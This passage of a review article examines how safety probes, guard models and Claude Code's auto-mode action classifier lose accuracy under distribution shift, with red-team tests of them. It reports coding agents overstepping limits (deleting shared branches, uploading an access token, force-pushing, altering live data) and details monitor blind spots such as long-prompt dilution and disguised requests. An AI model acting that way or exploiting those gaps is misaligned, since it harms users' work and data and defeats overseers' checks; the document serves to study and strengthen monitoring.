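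The easiest way to find these errors before deployment is to hold out whole tasks, as both studies did. Holding out random runs would have tested the probes under the most favorable conditions, because the training data would have included runs similar to each test run. The number of distinct tasks matters more here than the number of runs. Six of the 14 runs in the certification study reused one of just two sets of held-out tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues describe their percentages on new tasks as trends, not precise rates.

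### Training on altered scenes and instructions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the training and calibration runs more like deployment. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions and let the robot try again under the changed conditions. They used the new runs to train a SAFE-style probe and to set its threshold. Tests on a physical arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

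| Robot model on the physical arm | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | Alarm on every run, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both models, but with π0 its F1 score was lower than that of an alarm that fires every time. Such an alarm scores well on F1 when most runs fail, as about 58% of these did. The scores are averages over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%, and few people would use an alarm at the upper end of that range. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a better ranking, but they measured it only over the false-alarm rates that those limits happened to produce, so a higher figure could partly reflect a wider range of rates.

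One SAFECAST experiment trained a probe entirely on simulated runs and set its threshold on altered runs of a physical robot arm. On the real arm, the probe reached an F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data. This suggests that a probe can learn to rank real runs from plentiful simulated ones, provided that its threshold is set on the real robot. The gain may depend on which real-data probe is used for comparison, since SAFECAST's main result for the same robot model, also with real training data, was higher, at 0.541.

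When Rajaprakash and colleagues also made changes such as different lighting and table textures, the probe generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They also state that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, because altered versions of old tasks are not exchangeable with what the robot meets next.

### Retuning a hazard predictor on real images

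SafeLoop predicts hazards instead of task failure. Its predictor takes as input the last three camera frames, the arm's joint positions and the robot's next action. It estimates how likely a hazard is within a short time and how soon it would come, separately for the arm and for objects. About once a second, another small network, the decider, uses these estimates to decide whether the robot should continue, save its current position as safe, or move back to a saved position and try again.

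In 384 simulated runs with π0, SafeLoop cut the share of runs with a hazard to the arm from 20.8% to 5.2%, and the share with an object hazard from 30.2% to 6.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 59.4% to 59.6%. Moving back was important for reducing hazards. When the robot only chose a new action from where it was, arm hazards fell only to 16.6% and object hazards to 13.5%.

Lou and colleagues then tested SafeLoop on physical arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs of each task. Before the test, they retuned the predictor on labelled images from the real setup, but they moved the decider from simulation to the robot without retuning it. Hazards fell by about 78% on average across the three tasks, and the success rate stayed about the same.

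The decider could move from training to deployment unchanged because it receives no images, only joint positions, a few facts about the run and the predictor's estimates. These inputs mean the same thing in both settings as long as the predictor stays accurate. Retuning the predictor was meant to keep it accurate, but Lou and colleagues report no physical test of the original predictor, so we don't know how much error the retuning corrected. Their counts of hazards with the whole system running also don't show whether a predicted 30% risk was really 30%. They could have checked both by recording the original and retuned predictors' scores on the physical runs without SafeLoop, where nothing intervened to prevent hazards.

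## Detectors of harmful requests outside their training data

Companies that offer chatbots also use probes to estimate whether a request asks for help with something harmful. The robot-arm alarms became less accurate when the task changed, but for these detectors it is the text that changes. Prompts can be much longer, a conversation can turn harmful only after several messages, or a prompt can come from a kind of source missing from the training data.

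### Turning token scores into one score

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 version of Google's language model. Detection is difficult because many harmless requests resemble these. For example, a student may ask how a famous breach happened, or a programmer may ask the model to check code for vulnerabilities.

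A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a list of activations for each one. The probe takes the activations from a layer halfway through the model, and a small network turns them into a score for each token. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have another language model judge the prompt.

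The probe then has to combine the scores s₁ to s_n of all n tokens into one. It can average them, take an average with learned weights (softmax attention), or take the highest:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j,\qquad \text{attention}=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}},\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j s_j$$

Here a_j is a number, also computed from the activations, that sets the weight of token j. The actual probes add up several such scores, each computed with different learned weights.

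Suppose the probe gives each token in a 50-token harmful passage a score of 10 and each ordinary token a score of −1, and raises an alarm when its overall score is above 0. Suppose also that attention gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (a_j is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for ordinary ones).

| Rule | Passage in a prompt of 100 tokens | Passage in a prompt of 1 million tokens |
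|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

In the long prompt, the passage raises the mean by only 0.0006, a change that ordinary differences between texts would hide. Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it, because the million ordinary tokens still carry more than 99% of the total weight.

Kramár and colleagues write that they replaced softmax attention because it raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Softmax weights are exponential, so a few ordinary tokens with extreme weights can dominate the average, and a long prompt is more likely to contain such tokens. In the paper's main results, however, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, as expected from dilution.

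Taking the maximum prevents dilution, because the surrounding text can't lower the score of the harmful passage. But the maximum can only rise as a prompt gets longer. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. This is the same selection effect as choosing the lowest of 100 collision estimates.

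As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. A harmful passage of 50 tokens fills whole windows, so it still scores 10. If a stray ordinary token scores 5 and the other nine in its window score −1, the average with equal weights is −0.4, so the stray token no longer causes a false alarm.

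### Testing on prompts 900,000 tokens long

Kramár and colleagues kept long prompts out of the training data, because including them made training 22 times as expensive. The 3,175 training prompts were short requests and conversations, and only 41 of them were attacks spread over several turns. The validation data, used to choose thresholds, contained only short single requests.

The test data added long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens when harmless. To make them, the researchers surrounded coding questions or harmful requests with large amounts of open-source code. Even the short test prompts differed from the validation data, since the harmless ones were all about coding in the test and never about coding in validation. (An appendix does list some long prompts under validation, which contradicts the main description.)

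| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
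| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The attention probe's weakness appeared only on longer prompts. Tests on short prompts alone would have given little reason to reject it, because it missed about as many short attacks as the windowed probe and raised fewer false alarms. It was also among the best designs on 12 public datasets with no shift between training and test data.

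These are error rates at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the probes still scored harmful long prompts above harmless ones. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks with few false positives. The probe that used the maximum might have needed only a higher threshold. An AUROC computed on the long prompts alone would measure how well each probe separated them, but the main results don't include one.

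A longer validation set would also have helped choose among probes of the same design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. On the test data, some rejected versions did much better than the ones they kept, and for one design the version they kept was slightly worse than the median.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

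If one prompt in 10,000 asked for help with an attack, only about 1.3% of the windowed probe's alarms would be correct, given its error rates on short prompts. A second check can remove many of the false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. At the best setting, Flash classified 8% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misclassified.

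However, the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best threshold by testing different ones on the test data. A threshold chosen in advance might not do as well.

The second stage also can't correct a mistake on a prompt it never receives. In the example above, the mean probe gives a million-token attack almost the same score as harmless code. If that score is below the lower threshold, the attack never reaches Flash. The method depends on the probe's score being close to the threshold when the probe is wrong, and it may not be close on prompts unlike the training data.

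Several shifts still caused problems. The windowed probe missed twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. It also missed 42% of requests that the researchers had newly disguised to evade a detector, compared with 21% for Flash. It flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security, though the published percentages imply that this test had only 61 conversations. No detector was best on every kind of prompt. Google has put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products, but the published error rates come from the test sets, not from monitoring after release.

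### Leaving out a whole dataset

Kramár and colleagues had to choose which shifts to test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on every available dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. This method doesn't require anyone to guess what will change.

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful information, attempts to extract a password, and instructions planted in e-mails or tool outputs. The harmless ones included business e-mails and ordinary questions to a chatbot. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message.

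The classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when each dataset was randomly split between training and testing, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The chance that a harmless prompt scores above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This drop did not appear on the official test sets, which came from the same sources as the training data and on which the AUROC was 0.997.

Fomin found the same pattern with probes on three other models.

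| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper gives the gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. All four probes scored almost perfectly on the random split, so those scores didn't help predict which probe would do best outside its training data. Results varied even more on individual datasets. On one dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

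Part of the drop in AUROC may come from differences in score level between classifiers rather than from poor ranking. Fomin trains a separate classifier for each held-out dataset and pools all their scores. A classifier that gives low scores to its whole test set can therefore lower the pooled AUROC even if it ranks that dataset perfectly. But ranking also clearly failed on some datasets, since AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within the six that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

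### Recognising the dataset instead of the danger

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The Enron collection, for example, contains business e-mails that are all labelled harmless. A classifier that recognises the layout of an Enron e-mail can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. With a random split, this shortcut raises the test score, because the test data also contains Enron e-mails. The classifier flagged 0.8% of a separate set of Enron e-mails when its training data included Enron, and 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out.

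To check how easy the datasets are to tell apart, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. With the raw activations that the main detector uses, it was right 89.1% of the time.

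This shows that information about the source is available to a detector, but not that the detector relies on it. To look for features it might be relying on, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out dataset i, and took the smallest ratio:

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.06 when one is missing, r_j is 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depends on that dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier counted as shortcuts. The count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

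Deleting all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on five datasets with both labels still fell by an average of 12.5 points when each was left out of training.

Fomin tried seven remedies, mostly standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data.

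| Remedy | Change in the leave-one-out result |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that identifies the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 points |
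| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 points |

In the second remedy, the most informative failure, Fomin found the directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets and removed them before training the detector. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of planted instructions and lowered it by 34 points on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that indicate danger, so removing them also removes some of what indicates danger.

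Testing on a dataset left out of training only approximates deployment. If several datasets share the same authors or methods, the one left out will resemble the training data more than real traffic does. If the dataset is very artificial, the test may be too pessimistic. The test also does not measure how well the detector works once attackers adapt to it.

### Good ranking at the wrong end of the scale

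David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs, including versions of the averaging, attention and maximum rules that Kramár and colleagues compared. The basic probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on a random split, but the five designs scored only between 0.81 and 0.92 on unfamiliar sources. A better way of combining token scores, which can solve the problem of long prompts, evidently doesn't solve this one.

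A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can also perform very poorly at the thresholds people would use. AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a public chatbot can tolerate perhaps 1%. David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training and set the threshold separately for each one to give 1% false alarms. The basic probe then caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts in the mixed datasets. Since they had already corrected the threshold, that loss comes from the probe ranking some harmless prompts above malicious ones.

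A much milder shift had a similar effect. Ordinary typing errors lowered the basic probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. That probe reads the activations at a single token, so typing errors near that token affect it most. David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. A probe retrained on those activations caught 98.7% of malicious prompts with typing errors. On datasets left out of training, it caught 47.2%, compared with 38.9% for the basic probe.

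### Calibration of guard models

Fomin did not measure calibration, but the thresholds suggest that the probe's scores were badly calibrated. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. The best single threshold across all the datasets was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5, so many malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources received scores close to zero.

The most direct early evidence comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging users' requests and 11.4% for judging chatbots' replies. Most models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, but those verdicts were wrong too often to justify that confidence.

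Calibration can vary widely from one source to another, which averages don't show. The first Llama-Guard model had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. Calibration can also vary with the chatbot. When Llama-Guard2 judged replies to adversarial requests, its ECE was 5.8% for one chatbot's replies and 39.4% for another's. A company that updates its chatbot may therefore make its guard model less well calibrated, even if the guard model itself hasn't changed.

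On adversarial requests, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are right, most of that calibration error comes from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must then come from verdicts that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. Lowering the model's confidence would make that part of the error worse.

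The study tested several corrections, including temperature scaling tuned on one benchmark and applied to the others. This reduced the first Llama-Guard model's average ECE on requests from 28.5% to 26.3%, but raised the average ECE of the best model for replies from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Another, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. It gives the guard model a blank request and treats the answer as the model's built-in bias. Llama-Guard rated a blank request 75.5% likely to be safe. If it then rates a real request 60% safe and 40% unsafe, one divides each figure by its value for the blank:

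$$\frac{0.40/0.245}{0.60/0.755+0.40/0.245}\approx 0.67$$

The correction raises the probability of harm from 40% to 67%. It slightly improved calibration on requests for five of the six guard models, but raised WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.4% to 24.1%. It also made most models' calibration worse on replies.

The study also used blank text to find a shortcut much like the ones Fomin found. It paired real requests with a blank reply, which is harmless whatever the request. Llama-Guard3 rated the blank reply 62.9% likely to be safe after a safe request but only 16.4% after an unsafe one, so it was partly rating the request when it should have rated the reply.

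Newer guard models are better calibrated in some tests, as Lek and colleagues' comparison showed, but the improvement is uneven. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) presents a training method intended to make verdicts depend more on a text's meaning and less on its wording. The method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but their ECE on one benchmark was still between 0.23 and 0.29.

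When guard models write out their reasoning before a verdict, it can be hard to reduce their false alarms without missing much more harmful content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares one such model with a guard model that outputs only a label. The label-only model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. The reasoning model's written reasoning had already determined the answer before the verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms therefore had very few intermediate scores to use in setting a threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

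### Estimating whether a verdict is right

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) address both questions in one test by leaving whole datasets out of training and measuring calibration as well as ranking. Privacy rules may forbid anyone to read users' requests, so a company can't check whether its guard model's verdicts are right. The Microsoft researchers therefore train a second model on public data to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct.

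The test used three guard models and 13 datasets, with one dataset left out at a time. The datasets included many planted instructions as well as openly harmful requests. The guard models themselves missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful inputs on average.

The best second model ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.78), but it was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.206), and no other model that gave probabilities did better. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that operators can use the scores to decide which verdicts need a second check, but shouldn't use them to estimate how accurate a guard model is in production.

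The ranking is still useful. Overall, 33–44% of the guard models' verdicts were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues could reduce the error rate to 15% by keeping only the 38–52% of verdicts with the highest scores. But they used the correct labels for the test data to find the score cutoffs. An operator would need some labelled requests from deployment to find the right cutoff, and the privacy rules that make the method necessary may prevent that.

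## A classifier that approves a coding agent's actions

An AI agent can do harm while carrying out an innocent request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files, runs commands and sends data to other machines. By default, it used to ask the user before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the constant prompting led them to stop paying close attention to what they approved. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

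Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Each agent went further than the user intended while trying to finish its task. The classifier mainly targets this overeager behaviour and mistakes about what an action will affect.

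### What the classifier reads

The classifier is a language model with a long set of written rules. At launch it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands, because the agent might persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe, or instructions planted in a web page might mislead both the agent and the classifier. A separate probe, similar in purpose to those on Gemini, checks incoming content for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

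Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching real overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the chosen design, though, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

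Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check file reads, file searches, or edits to files inside the project, where version control records changes. Users can also pre-approve narrow types of command. Auto mode suspends broader permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that even a narrow permission can let a destructive command through, and offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. The classifier's error rates therefore reflect only part of the protection a user gets.

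### Two stages and their error rates

The first stage gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", the second stage receives the same input and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
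| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |

An action runs if either stage allows it. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of the dangers, and the second stage releases a share m₂ of those that the first caught, the total share missed is

$$m=m_1+(1-m_1)\,m_2$$

The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions (m₁), and the two stages together missed 17% (m), so the slower second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had flagged (m₂). These made up about three in five of the missed overeager actions. The second stage also released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged and 4% of the leaks.

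At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a classifier that checks 500 actions in a session wrongly blocks about two. Auto mode continues the session after a block, giving the agent the reason and telling it to look for a safer way. It brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

An agent that retries after a block can also give a dangerous plan more than one chance to get through. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and auto mode instructs the agent not to work around a block, but the error rate per action still does not measure how often repeated attempts succeed.

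The false-positive rate may also be higher outside Anthropic. By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and its linked repositories. Anthropic says the classifier blocks uploads to a company's other repositories or storage until someone lists them as trusted. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce that figure if the classifier checked about 26 actions per session, though Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful.

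### Why 17% and 5.7% are not directly comparable

The two test sets contain different kinds of danger, so the difference between synthetic tests and real use may not explain the whole gap between 5.7% and 17%. A command that sends passwords to an unknown website is suspicious whatever the user asked for, and most of the evidence is in the command itself. Whether deleting a branch is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it, so the classifier has to work out what the user wanted. Measuring the effect of realism alone would require real and synthetic examples of the same danger.

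Results from a similar product suggest that the kind of danger alone can greatly affect how often a check misses it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a check that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. In synthetic tests, the check missed 9.7% of overeager actions, but only 0.7% of actions in which planted instructions made the agent leak data or run hostile code. The second rate rose to 9.8% when the tests also included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

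The small number of real cases adds uncertainty. In Anthropic's test, 17% of 52 is about nine misses. For a measured rate p̂ in n cases, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions, which gives a confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The interval for synthetic leaks is about 4% to 7%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but 52 actions are too few to estimate the miss rate for overeager actions precisely.

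Even this interval is only approximate, because the results on the 52 cases may not be simple counts. The first stage's 6.6% can't be a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. Both it and the 17% could be averages over repeated runs.

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, so the miss rate on new cases of the same kind may be higher than 17%.

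### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history and can erase other people's work. The mistake is to treat the clean-up request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the written rules, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

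Anthropic's current documentation sets a strict standard for consent. A request to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. For data leaks, newer versions no longer rely on judging consent, because the rules block the action even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

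Models can also recognise a danger but underrate it. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had 16 language models score 2,904 records of coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. Its paper, *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), measured ranking and calibration separately. Claude models ranked the records best, and Opus 4.8 reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. But Claude models often identified a violation and then scored it too low.

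In one session, the user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production process that made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8. Sonnet 4.6, the model that auto mode used at launch, identified the violation but scored it 2. Opus 4.8 scored it 5, and two GPT models scored it 7. With a blocking threshold of 7, both Claude models would have allowed the action.

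Apollo Research's reference scores also came from language models, and it used its own instructions on complete sessions. The study therefore does not measure auto mode's errors. We can't tell whether auto mode also ranks dangers well but underrates them, because its classifier outputs a decision instead of a probability, and Anthropic has not published a ranking or calibration measure for it.

On deliberately ambiguous tasks, which differ greatly from ordinary use, *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions.

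### Auto mode against 1,053 human reviewers

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that it has since become the default for all interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. Anthropic justified the change by comparing auto mode with human approval, since a classifier that misses some dangers may still be safer than a tired person.

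Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

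The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts give the following breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Having them review the commands auto mode allowed would have caught only six more. Fatigue reduced the share of dangerous commands they refused from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

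In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that they review a whole plan more carefully than a series of individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, so for users in those sessions the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review.

The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode stops obvious dangers better than people who approve actions out of habit, but weaker evidence about how it compares with careful reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test cases where it was unclear whether the user had consented, which auto mode handled badly in March. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode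 was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The study also gives no false-positive rate for auto mode, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, either. If the testers saw only 20 different commands between them, the 89% would be much weaker evidence of how the classifier handles new commands than if all 1,053 tests had used different ones.

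The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He asks for more independent confirmation of the results and prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had flagged

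Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

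Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level tested. These sessions come from real use, so they avoid the artificial setting of the tester study. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the pipeline may have flagged sessions at different rates in the two modes.

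Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions contained serious unrequested harm in both modes. If the pipeline flagged 159 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, and caught all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful. Auto mode would look much safer even though the risk was the same. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out.

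People also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake can do more damage, so manual sessions may have been riskier from the start. A better comparison would assign the mode at random and draw a random sample of sessions from each group.

The grading may also have systematic errors. Anthropic doesn't identify the model that graded the sessions or report how often people checked its grades. If it was a Claude model, it may have wrongly accepted the same actions as the classifier, since Apollo Research found that Claude models tend to make similar errors when they score agents.

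### Tests by outside companies

Apollo also tested auto mode itself in a two-week pilot, inserting synthetic failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then shared successful attacks and recommendations with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then repeated the test and included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

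The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures combine the new attacks with ones Anthropic had already seen, so they may overstate the improvement on unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic also reports that after the changes, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the changed classifier, which may also block more harmless actions than before.

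The extra information helps with concept shift, since the same upload command is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. However, Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns that a monitor with more context is slower, more expensive and more exposed to planted instructions.

Anthropic published the miss rates, which Apollo's short account of the pilot does not include. Apollo has a commercial interest because it sells a competing monitor and plans to offer more tests of this kind. The attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, and Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

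Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, when the models ran with no permission checks, the attacks still succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about what the classifier adds.

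### Similar checks from OpenAI and Apollo

OpenAI's Auto-review works differently from auto mode. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that need to leave it. In an example based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found another way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

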